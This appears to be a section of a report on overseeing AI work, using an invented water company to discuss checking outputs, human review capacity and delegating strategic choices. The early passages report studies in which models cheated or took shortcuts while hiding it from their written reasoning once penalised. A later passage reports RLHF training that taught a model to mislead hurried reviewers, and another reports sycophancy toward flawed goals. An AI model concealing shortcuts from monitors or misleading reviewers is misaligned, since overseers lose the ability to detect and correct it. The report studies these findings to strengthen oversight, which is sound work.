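*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared judging each step of a solution with judging only the final answer. People marked 800,000 steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems. The researchers trained one scoring model on those marks and another on whether the final answers were right, then had each model choose the best of many solutions to new problems. The model trained on steps chose a correct solution 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the model trained on final answers.

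In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that judging each reasoning step and judging only the final answer led to almost the same rate of correct answers. But when only the final answer was judged, more of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning. This is a concern for new problems, where faulty reasoning that happened to work on earlier ones may well fail.

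Both studies judged reasoning that was part of the answer. Many AI systems also write out private reasoning before answering, and this reasoning can misrepresent how they reached the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time.

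Punishing bad reasoning can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training accident at Google in which a penalty meant for shortcuts in the model's behaviour also affected its written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model discussed in its reasoning fell by 61%, which would have looked like success to anyone reading it. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

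This is only one training run, but its result matches an earlier experiment at OpenAI. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model when its reasoning showed that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

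The water company should therefore treat the two kinds of reasoning differently. It can demand a full calculation with every scheme, check each line and reject any scheme whose calculation contains an error, because the case for the scheme depends on that calculation. If it can also see the AI system's private reasoning, it should read it for warning signs, such as a remark that the network model has a flaw the system could exploit. It shouldn't reward the system for private reasoning that lacks warning signs, because that may remove the signs without stopping the behaviour.

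### Testing a checker before relying on it

A machine checker is itself unproven, but the company can test it fairly cheaply by planting errors. Leike recommends a randomised trial in which each evaluator sees either an original answer or a copy with a deliberate flaw, without knowing which, and some evaluators have AI help. The difference between the groups shows how much the AI helps. In early OpenAI work on text summaries, people who saw AI-written criticisms found more flaws than people who didn't.

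For the water company, the trial could go like this:

1. Take 120 written schemes that engineers have already examined closely.
2. In 60 of them, plant one serious error each, such as a saving counted twice, a wrong unit or a pressure that would burst old mains.
3. In the other 60, make a harmless change of about the same size.
4. Run the checker on all 120, and count both the errors it misses and the sound schemes it rejects.

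The harmless changes address a problem raised during Leike's talk, which is that a checker might notice a change to the text without noticing that it is wrong. The risk is greatest when the same AI system plants the errors and looks for them, since it may recognise its own work. Errors planted by people, however, are often too easy to find. The company should use both kinds of error and report the results separately.

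Suppose the checker misses 6 of the 60 planted errors and rejects 12 of the 60 sound schemes. Its false-pass rate is about 10%, though anything from 4% to 20% is plausible, and its false-rejection rate is about 20%. Even catching all 60 errors would leave some doubt, because a checker with a true miss rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of doing so.

False alarms need as much attention as misses, because somebody has to investigate them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested AI critics on computer code, partly with bugs that people had inserted. The critics alone caught about as many bugs as people and critics together, but they reported more problems that didn't exist.

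Planted errors cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of, so the company should also test the checker on finished schemes, which contain mistakes nobody anticipated. It should take the same precautions as for any test on past cases. The recorded verdicts may be wrong. Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify, whose labels came from mathematicians with doctoral-level training, and found that five of the 42 solutions marked valid were not. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) notes that OpenAI once judged one of its own proofs likely to be correct, then had to reassess it after experts criticized it. When the checker disagrees with an old verdict, someone should re-examine the case before marking the checker wrong.

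The last precaution is to use a checker that differs from the generator. Lu and colleagues studied 37 models and found that checking worked especially well when the checker came from a different model family. OSVerify normally uses one model for both of its tasks, so an error that the model can't detect never reaches the validator.

A second checker can miss the same errors as the first even if a different developer built it, as Nanoda's failure alongside Lean showed. The company can measure the overlap by running both checkers on the same 60 planted errors. If each misses six, independent checkers would rarely have more than one or two of those misses in common. If they have five in common, the second checker adds very little, and replacing it with another language model that reads the same documents may not help. An engineer who digs a hole and looks at the pipe can catch an error in the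 map that both checkers miss.

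## Using limited human review time

Machine checks reduce the number of options a person has to read, but somebody still has to read the rest. That person has a fixed number of working hours, while an AI system can generate more options at any time.

### Why a review queue fails suddenly

Suppose options arrive at random and one reviewer clears five a day on average. A standard result from queueing theory gives the mean time between an option's arrival and a decision:

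mean time in days = 1 / (5 − arrivals per day)

| Arrivals per day | Mean time to a decision | Options waiting or under review, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 day | 4 |
| 4.5 | 2 days | 9 |
| 4.9 | 10 days | 49 |
| 5 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Going from 4 to 4.5 arrivals a day adds one day to the wait. Going from 4.5 to 4.9, a smaller increase, adds eight.

The wait grows this way because a reviewer can't save idle time from a quiet day for a busy one. Backlogs form by chance at any arrival rate, and only spare capacity clears them. With four arrivals a day, the reviewer can reduce the backlog by one option a day, so a backlog of ten lasts about ten days. With 4.9 arrivals a day, it shrinks by only a tenth of an option a day and lasts about 100 days.

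The formula assumes that one reviewer takes options in order, that options arrive independently and are never withdrawn, and that review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took the same time, the three waits would be 0.6, 1.1 and 5.1 days, but the queue would still grow without limit at five arrivals a day. Options that arrive in batches, as an AI system's often do, wait longer. The figures are long-run averages. If the reviewer started with no backlog and 4.9 options arrived a day, the average wait would take years to reach ten days, so a few good months don't show that the rate is safe.

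The invented water company's expert can review five schemes a week, so the same table applies with weeks as the unit of time. If the AI system generates 17 schemes a week, four pass the company's screen and reach the expert, and the mean wait is one week. At 21 schemes a week the mean wait is 15 weeks, and at 22 the queue keeps growing.

The easiest way to shorten a queue is to read less carefully. At 4.9 arrivals a day, a reviewer who speeds up from five options a day to six cuts the mean wait from ten days to less than one. Adding a second reviewer to the same queue would cut it to about a quarter of a day without anyone hurrying, but the company would have to pay that person. Skimming seems harmless because the errors reviewers miss may not appear for years.

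### How often people catch a hidden error

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well 36 people who knew Python could oversee an AI coding agent. Each participant had the agent write six short programs, in two rounds of three. In each round, one program was correct, one had an error that the supplied tests caught, and one had a "silent defect", an error that the tests missed. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read, run and edit the code, and could question the agent about it. After the first round, they saw how their solutions had done.

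Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the study's 71 silent-defect cases with a usable result. In the other 43, they handed over the program with the defect still in it. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for the failures as for the successes, at 4.12 versus 4.30 in the first round and 3.94 versus 4.22 in the second.

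Few of the failures came from doing nothing. The researchers traced how far participants got in each case:

| What participants did | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop is between the first two rows, where people checked something that had little to do with how the program might fail. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the total should then be zero.

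Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the cases they fixed and 5.8 on the ones they didn't. Some of the extra time was probably spent repairing errors after finding them. Skill seemed to help, since the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants recognised the defect more often when they made extra checks, though they were no more likely to make them. Seeing their first results may have helped them recognise defects, but practice could also explain the improvement. A visible error seemed to put people on guard only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible error, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so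 the effect is uncertain.

These were short exercises with low stakes, and success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. The 61% failure rate can't serve as a general false-pass rate for human reviewers, but applying it to the water company example shows how much the assumed rate matters. The company's screen passes nine good schemes and 38 bad ones. If an expert then approved 10% of the bad schemes and rejected 20% of the good ones, 65% of the approved schemes would work. If the expert approved 61% of the bad schemes and rejected no good ones, only 28% of the approved schemes would work, and rolling one out untested would lose money on average.

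Training can also make a generator's mistakes harder to spot. Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people approve of, or that a scoring model predicts they would approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program. People approved more of the model's answers after it had this training, although the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the stories and 18 for the programs.

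Later work has undermined those figures. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) reports that the training process cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The scoring model never saw the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The critics then repeated one of the three experiments with a newer model, the full stories and some smaller changes, and this time training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the tests on people.

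The original researchers replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, saying they had deliberately withheld the story from the scoring model because real reviewers lack the time to check long documents. The critics are right that the experiment is a poor guide to ordinary training, and they accept that rewarding approval can create an incentive to mislead. The experiment is more relevant to a company that trains its generator on a rushed expert's verdicts. If the expert approves schemes without time to check the facts about the pipes, that training would reward persuasive writing.

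### Why people defer to a machine, and what might help

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect it with related problems. People who see a machine's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it. People who must approve one request after another stop paying attention to them. People who rarely do a job lose the skill they need to take over, which Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. If developers train AI systems on careless approvals, the problem could reinforce itself.

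Some of this deference is deliberate. Before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when a task was unimportant, when they were short of time or when the system had been doing well. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Checking less after a run of successes is reasonable if the successes are real, but a reviewer who has missed several silent defects will also think the system has been doing well.

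Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important points and displays that help people follow what an agent is doing. They also want employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and keep their skills in use. They base these proposals on research into automation and human attention, so it is uncertain how much each would help people review the work of today's AI agents. Prompting people to think before they rely on advice has more direct support. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that such prompts can reduce overreliance on AI.

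The water company could apply this by asking its expert to write down three things before reading the AI system's case for a scheme: a rough estimate of the saving, the most likely way for the scheme to fail, and a test that would reveal that failure. The test matters most, because participants in the coding study usually went wrong by checking something irrelevant.

### What happened to review when output doubled

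He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it means accepting it. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the final month, active developers were each proposing 2.1 times as many changes as in early 2025.

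The total number of proposed changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled, and the company changed how it reviewed:

| Share of changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The first row and the growth in volume together imply that about nine times as many changes went through without human review. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

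The share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the human review may have been unnecessary, the AI reviewers may have caught the same errors, or the errors may not have surfaced yet. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, but they say the revert rate doesn't capture many defects, outages and problems that make code harder to maintain, so they can't rule out hidden harm.

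People seem to have reviewed AI-written changes at least as much as others. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merging, and drew about 9% more human comments, than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The study is good evidence of how much people reviewed the changes, but only weak evidence of how well they reviewed them.

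*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code for AI research and development from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The rate for changes with signs of AI use was typically eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among the contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use, so AI doesn't explain the whole difference. All these rates count any formal review, whether or not the reviewer understood the code.

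Evidence from software may not carry over to other work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, call software engineering an exception because programs can check its results and errors appear quickly. In law, a qualified practitioner has to assess the work. The software company could automate much of its review and watch for reverts within weeks, but the water company would have to wait three years for comparable evidence.

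Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to measure how much of the extra code written with AI became finished products. Coding activity rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, 140% with the addition of interactive agents and 180% with the addition of autonomous ones. MIT Sloan reports that the 180% increase led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. AI also increased the number of new apps in app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

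Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so extra AI effort is a poor substitute for missing human effort. As an illustration, if the standard economic formula uses that elasticity and weights the two kinds of effort equally, doubling AI effort while human effort stays fixed raises output by 21%, and unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%.

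Review is only one possible bottleneck, because people also decide what to build, test it and look for customers. The study doesn't measure how carefully anyone reviewed code. Quartz (2026) notes that its measures of quality are indirect, that it leaves out companies' internal software and that some of the extra code may not have been released yet.

A reviewer can also stop accepting work. The computer scientist Donald Knuth rewards readers who find mistakes in *The Art of Computer Programming*. In *Recent News* (2026), he announced a temporary moratorium on error reports because the rise of AI had brought "more reports than I can possibly handle". He gives no figures and doesn't say whether the reports were any good, but he does thank a reader who used Claude to find a serious bug in one of Knuth's programs.

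On the same page, Knuth asks readers to write to him if they have carefully checked certain difficult exercises and found them correct. Nobody has reported errors in these exercises, and Knuth suspects this is because nobody has checked them closely. A low number of reverts could also mean that nobody has checked the changes closely.

### Can human checking get faster?

Catalini and colleagues expect the shortage of review time to get worse. In their model, automation keeps getting cheaper while verification still depends on people's time, which widens the "measurability gap" between what AI agents can do and what people can verify.

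The gap between what AI systems produce and what people can check could grow quickly. Suppose a company checks everything its AI systems produce today, then doubles that output every year while increasing its review capacity by 10% a year. It could check 17% of the output after three years and 5% after five. If its review capacity also doubled every year, it could still check everything, so the forecast depends on how fast review capacity can grow.

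Catalini and colleagues argue that review capacity may even shrink because of what they call the missing junior loop. People learn to judge work by first doing routine work, so automating junior jobs reduces the supply of future reviewers. Senior experts may add to the problem by turning their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them.

The damage could take years to appear. A firm might have 20 reviewers, one of whom retires each year, and ten juniors at different stages of a ten-year training. If it stops hiring juniors today, one will still qualify each year for the next ten years. The number of reviewers will start to fall only after that, and rebuilding it will take another ten years.

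Some early evidence supports this argument. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, reports that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by around 16%. Catalini told Murray, "The ladder is breaking." The fall is consistent with the missing junior loop, but it could have other causes, and it doesn't show that future reviewers will be less able.

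The assumption that human checking can't speed up much is the most doubtful part of the model. In the study by He and colleagues, the typical reviewer's commented reviews stayed at about three a month while the load doubled, and the company kept up by having work bypass human reviewers. This seems to support the assumption, but it reflects what busy engineers chose to do, and they could surely have managed more than three commented reviews a month.

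There is also evidence that the right help lets experts catch more errors, or confirm more results, per hour. With Lean, experts need to read only the formal statements of OpenAI's proofs, and OSVerify sends people fewer invalid solutions. In the coding study, people caught nearly twice as many silent defects in the second round as in the first.

The assumption is therefore wrong for work that people can turn into a proof or a calculation, including some parts of a leakage scheme. It is more plausible for judgements such as how repair crews will respond to a new schedule, because the expert learns from outcomes that take three years to arrive.

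Catalini and colleagues recommend better tools for observing AI systems and simulated practice that builds skill more quickly. The water company could give junior engineers its old schemes with the results hidden, ask them to judge each one, and show them the results the same day. This would replace some of the practice they lose when AI does the routine design work, but only for the kinds of scheme the company has tried before.

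### Choosing what people review

The water company should first limit intake, because no reviewing method can keep up with a queue that keeps growing. A limit of four schemes a week leaves the expert a fifth of the week for busy periods and revised schemes. The company can hold the rest back and send the most promising one whenever a place opens. This is better than a complete stop like Knuth's, which also turns away useful submissions.

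Next, the company should require whoever submits a scheme to supply evidence for it. Asking for a longer or better-written case won't help, because AI has made writing easy. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* describes a study of 5 million cover letters on the job site Freelancer.com. As applicants began to use AI, the correlation between tailoring a letter to the job and getting a callback fell by 51%, and employers relied more on applicants' work histories.

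Tests can lose their value in the same way. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that when one AI system writes both a program and its tests, the tests are not independent evidence. The reviewer has to check both the program and whether the tests match what the user wanted. The water company should therefore ask for evidence that the AI system can't produce alone, such as a new flow measurement by the company's own staff. It should also choose the test for each scheme itself, or at least have an engineer choose it before seeing the AI system's results.

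The company can then rank the remaining schemes by how much is at stake and how uncertain it is about each one. Like an early test, a review is worth doing only if it could change the decision. The table uses the report's usual invented figures for the company and assumes an expert who passes 10% of bad schemes and rejects 20% of good ones.

| Chance that the scheme works | Best decision without a review | Average gain from a review |
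|---|---|---|
| 2% | Drop it | £0.1 million |
| 19% | Run a full trial | £0.8 million |
| 50% | Run a full trial | £0.4 million |
| 95% | Roll it out | nothing |

Reviewing the scheme with a 95% chance of working is worthless because even a rejection would leave it with an 81% chance, just enough to roll it out anyway. Reviewing the scheme with a 19% chance is worth the most because a rejection saves the cost of a trial. If every sum of money were ten times larger, the gains from review would be too, so a large scheme with a moderate chance of success should be reviewed first.

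The table leaves out irreversible harm. Any scheme that could burst old mains should go to the expert, however confident the company is that it will work. He et al. similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to track what people no longer check.

Ranking leaves some decisions that nobody reviews, and the estimates used for ranking may be wrong. The company should therefore audit a random sample of these decisions. Suppose, as another invented example, that its AI system also issues 5,000 small repair orders a year without prior review. If a share *b* of them is bad, the chance of finding no bad orders in a random sample of *n* is (1 − *b*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest bad share that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

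largest plausible bad share = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If an auditor finds no bad orders in a sample of 60, up to about 5% of all orders, or nearly 250 a year, could still be bad. If the auditor finds one, that upper limit rises to about 8%. To lower it to 1%, the auditor would need to find no bad orders in a sample of 300.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every bad order. An auditor who caught only 39% of them, the share of silent defects that participants fixed in the coding study, could find nothing wrong in 60 orders even if 12% of all orders were bad. The company would then need to sample about 150 orders to restore the 5% limit. The sample must also be random, because an auditor who picks the nearest or simplest repairs learns only about those.

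Auditing works best for large numbers of small, similar decisions. It is too slow for the leakage schemes, because 60 full reviews would take the expert 12 weeks and 300 would take more than a year. It can also easily miss a rare disaster, so the company still needs to review the most dangerous orders before anyone carries them out.

Finally, the company should plant known errors to find out how many its reviewers miss. The method is the same as for testing a machine checker, except that the altered schemes go into the expert's ordinary queue. The expert should know that some schemes contain planted errors, but not which ones, and a colleague must remove those schemes before anyone acts on them. The planted errors should resemble silent defects, because errors that an automatic check would catch don't test the expert.

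Reviewers can also use the results to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose they catch 12 of 20 planted errors and find 15 real ones in the same period. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, there were about 25 real errors, and about ten remain. Real errors are often harder to find, so the number remaining is probably higher.

Each planted error takes a place in the queue. If 4.5 schemes arrive each week and the company adds one planted error for every 20 schemes, the mean wait rises from two weeks to 3.6. But the expert can learn about a missed error the same day instead of after three years. The company should use the results to set the expert's workload, not to blame someone it has overloaded. If the expert misses more planted errors in weeks when the queue is long, the company should lower its limit on intake.

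## Deciding which strategic choices to delegate

A company that is short of reviewers can let its AI system make some choices without human approval. The invented water company already does this with its 5,000 small repair orders a year. A bad order wastes a crew's morning, but the crew usually notices the mistake, and the company has thousands more orders in which to improve.

A *strategic choice*, by contrast, has effects that last for years. The company makes it only once and can't easily reverse it, and the result depends on how other people respond. Suppose the water company must decide whether to spend its next ten years' budget on replacing its old mains or on controlling the pressure in them. Once it has signed the contracts and dug up the streets, switching would be expensive. If it chooses replacement, contractors may raise their prices, and the regulator may respond to early progress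 by setting a tougher target.

It is also hard to find out who makes such choices well. Someone who picks the better of two options 70% of the time needs about 37 choices with known results to show that this isn't luck, and someone who is right 60% of the time needs about 150. Both figures allow a 5% chance of mistaking luck for skill and a 20% chance of missing real skill. At two strategic choices a year, the first person would need about 18 years and the second 75, plus the wait for the last results.

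Boards can't wait for a long record, so they trust people with short records of success, which luck can easily produce. If 20 managers each made five strategic choices by tossing a coin, there would be a 47% chance that at least one of them got all five right. An AI system can build a record faster, because it can forecast the results of hundreds of other people's ventures at once.

### The case for letting a model choose

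*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) studied language models' predictions about 30 American technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public pledges money to proposed products. The projects had launched after the models' training data ended and were still raising money. Forecasters saw a 500-word summary of each project, without its name or the amount raised so far. Nineteen models compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons each, and predicted which project in each pair would raise more. Counting the wins gave a full ranking. The researchers put the predictions on a public archive before the results were known.

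The human forecasters used the same summaries. The researchers recruited 346 managers to judge three pairs each and pooled their answers into one ranking. Three experts with business-school training and experience in fields such as investment ranked all 30 projects on camera, without AI or a search engine.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order | Money raised by its top five, as a share of the true top five's |
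|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best of the three experts | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst of the three experts | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

If the better of two leakage schemes is worth £5 million more than the other, choosing correctly 79% of the time instead of 67% is worth an average of £0.6 million per choice. A company that insists on human judgement forgoes that gain, and the loss does not appear in its accounts.

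Gemini, the best model, did worse when the researchers averaged its ranking with the best expert's, and the correlation fell to 0.67. They warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a person with the final say over a better forecaster mostly adds errors. They suggest that a model might be better because it can weigh many weak signals at once, has learned from far more cases than any manager has seen, and is less likely to give different answers to the same question on different days.

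The advantage may also grow as models improve. Among these models, which date from autumn 2025, those that scored higher on a test of expert-level reasoning tended to rank the projects better.

### How far the Kickstarter result carries

Thirty projects is a small sample. The best model's lead over the pooled managers is very unlikely to be luck, but a lead as large as the one it had over the best expert could arise by chance about 6% of the time.

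The 0.74 is also the best of 19 results, picked after the scores were known, so the optimizer's curse applies. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test with the models on 26 new projects, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.63, and GPT-5 Mini fell from 0.71 to 0.49. Part of the drop came from the new set being harder, since more of its projects raised almost identical sums. But the 19 models averaged 0.51 on the first set, still higher than the best expert, so picking the winner afterwards explains only part of the lead.

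The managers ranked the field badly but picked their top five about as well as the leading models did (last column of the table), and an investor cares mostly about the top. However, two projects, a control ring for computer users and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 78% of the money that went to the true top five. The results in that column therefore depend mostly on who picked those two, which is too little evidence to show who is good at picking winners.

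A bigger problem for strategy is that the forecasters predicted a short-term outcome, the money pledged to campaigns that all ended within a month of the forecasts. That is only a proxy for lasting success, since a project can raise a lot of money and never deliver a product. No forecaster had to carry out the choice, and no rival reacted to it. The human-AI "teams" were averages of separate rankings, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a manager reads and challenges a model's reasoning.

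Csaszar and colleagues accept most of these limits and recommend models mainly for early screening. Their advice fits the water company's 200 schemes fairly well, since they are numerous, similar and described in writing, but it doesn't fit the choice between new mains and pressure control.

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) is an earlier study that looks similar but answers a different question. In one experiment, GPT-3.5, now a very old model, scored 138 business plans from a startup competition. Its scores correlated at 0.52 with those of the investors who judged the competition. In a second experiment, 250 people with investment experience rated plans written by the same model slightly above the entrepreneurs' own plans for the same ten businesses.

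Neither result shows that the model was right, because the study didn't follow what happened to the businesses. Individual judges agreed only weakly with one another, so they can't all have predicted success well. Even if the judges' scores correlated with later success at 0.45, a model whose scores correlated with theirs at 0.52 could have a correlation with success anywhere from −0.53 to almost 1.

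### Forecasting events and running a company

Forecasting contests give a longer record. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which a team of AI systems, or bots, answers the same questions as a team of professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's score per question against the professionals, where zero means equally good:

| Season | Bot team's score |
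|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The gap between the professional team and the bot team is now too small to tell which is better. The spring contest had 99 shared questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. According to Metaculus, the true gap could have been anything from 4.9 points in the professionals' favour to 2.4 in the bots'. The best individual people remain ahead of the best individual bots, though by less than before. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so adding more bots to the team did not help.

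de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes a change of mind over the same period. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that models couldn't compete with the best people and now thinks they are close.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 from its own benchmark, although the human forecasts in it date from 2024. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, objects that on questions taken from prediction markets, forecasters are given the market price, and 442 of the 527 tested did worse than if they had copied it. None reliably beat the price after Dominus corrected for the number of forecasters tested. Without that correction, if all 527 had merely matched the price, about 26 would pass an ordinary 5% test of beating it by luck.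 The objection also applies to the human superforecasters, so it casts more doubt on how much skill the benchmark measures than on how AI models compare with them.

Good forecasts would help a board, but these questions are about events that somebody will eventually observe. A strategic choice needs a forecast for each option, and the board will see the result of only the option it chooses. If the water company replaces its mains, it will never learn exactly what pressure control would have saved.

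*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested the whole job in a simulation. A model runs a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients. It has to infer what customers want from sales records and complaints. A competitor keeps raising customers' expectations, partly in response to the model's own improvements. Each of 16 models had three attempts.

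| | Cash at the end of the best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| The other 13 models | $0.4 million or less | 21 of 39 |
| Fixed rules, without a language model | $15.8 million | none reported |

The top three models could do some of the work, such as writing programs to predict which customers would leave and how much cash would remain. But a real company gets only one run, and four of these models' nine runs ended in bankruptcy.

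The fixed rules beat every model by setting prices once, concentrating on a few groups of customers and adjusting capacity to demand. The comparison is harsh on the models because the researchers tuned the rules by trying many versions in the same simulator. The benchmark also doesn't show whether human managers would do better, and newer models may. Still, the result suggests an option between keeping a choice and delegating it. A company can ask an AI system to propose a simple policy, have people examine it, and then follow it. People then review one policy instead of 500 days of decisions.

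A chooser also needs to notice when its instructions make no sense. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with people even when they are wrong. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested four models on business tasks that contained a manager's mistake. In one task, a product meant to relieve loneliness worldwide had to achieve "broad market adoption", which the manager defined as 100 users in the first month. Three of the four models accepted this definition and built a plan on it, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won the Kickstarter tournament.

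The models did better with more obvious faults. Two firmly objected to an arithmetically impossible sales target, and three refused to invent the cause of an incident for a customer report. The results show that a model can be good at ranking options and still accept a bad goal. The researchers used only one scenario for each type of fault, which is too few to tell how often any model gives in.

### Reasons to keep the choice, and replies to them

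People may disagree about the goal. Suppose replacing the mains would save 10 million litres a day and add £8 a year to each household's bill, while pressure control would save 6 million and add £2. The choice depends on whether saving each extra million litres a day is worth adding £1.50 a year to every bill. An AI system can calculate that figure, but whether customers ought to pay it can't be determined from data.

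When a trade-off is this simple, people can settle the figure and delegate everything else. Stating the figure openly might even improve the argument, and clear instructions also seem to help the model. When Ozturk Birim and colleagues had experts clear up the ambiguities in 30 business tasks, a model's score for respecting the constraints, as judged by another model, rose from 3.2 to 4.5 out of 5. This approach works less well when people discover what they care about only by comparing real options, such as when residents learn which streets will close.

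Rivals adapt, and a rival that has bought the same model can ask it what it would do in the company's place. In CEO-Bench, the task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Chen and colleagues removed the competitor. AI systems have mastered Go, StarCraft and Diplomacy, where opponents also adapt, but those games have fixed rules and allow endless practice, unlike markets. Human managers don't get that practice either, so this counts against trusting anyone's strategic record, not just an AI's, and in favour of choices that leave room to change course.

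The water company's neighbours may be using the same model too. In the Kickstarter tournament, most versions of GPT-5 produced rankings with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 with one another. Csaszar and colleagues give a formula for how many independent opinions *n* correlated ones are worth:

independent opinions = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

If ten water companies use models whose opinions have a correlation of 0.9, they have the equivalent of 1.1 independent opinions. If they relied on managers whose opinions had a correlation of, say, 0.3, they would have 2.7. One error shared by the models could therefore lead all ten companies to seek the same contractors for the same unsuitable pipes.

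Human managers also copy one another and hire the same consultants, and companies can give a shared model different private data. A company may still gain by using the most accurate model available, even if the whole industry becomes more fragile. This argument is therefore stronger for a regulator than for a board, because a regulator could ask companies which models they rely on and require some companies to decide by other means.

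Managers who stop making choices risk losing skill, just as reviewers do. Ranking strangers' gadgets is a small part of a manager's work, so managers have skill to lose even though the worst expert in the tournament did little better than chance. The company's engineers know which valves stick and which crews ignore instructions, and the company needs people who can take over if the system fails. It can preserve some of that ability by having managers write down their own choice before they see the model's.

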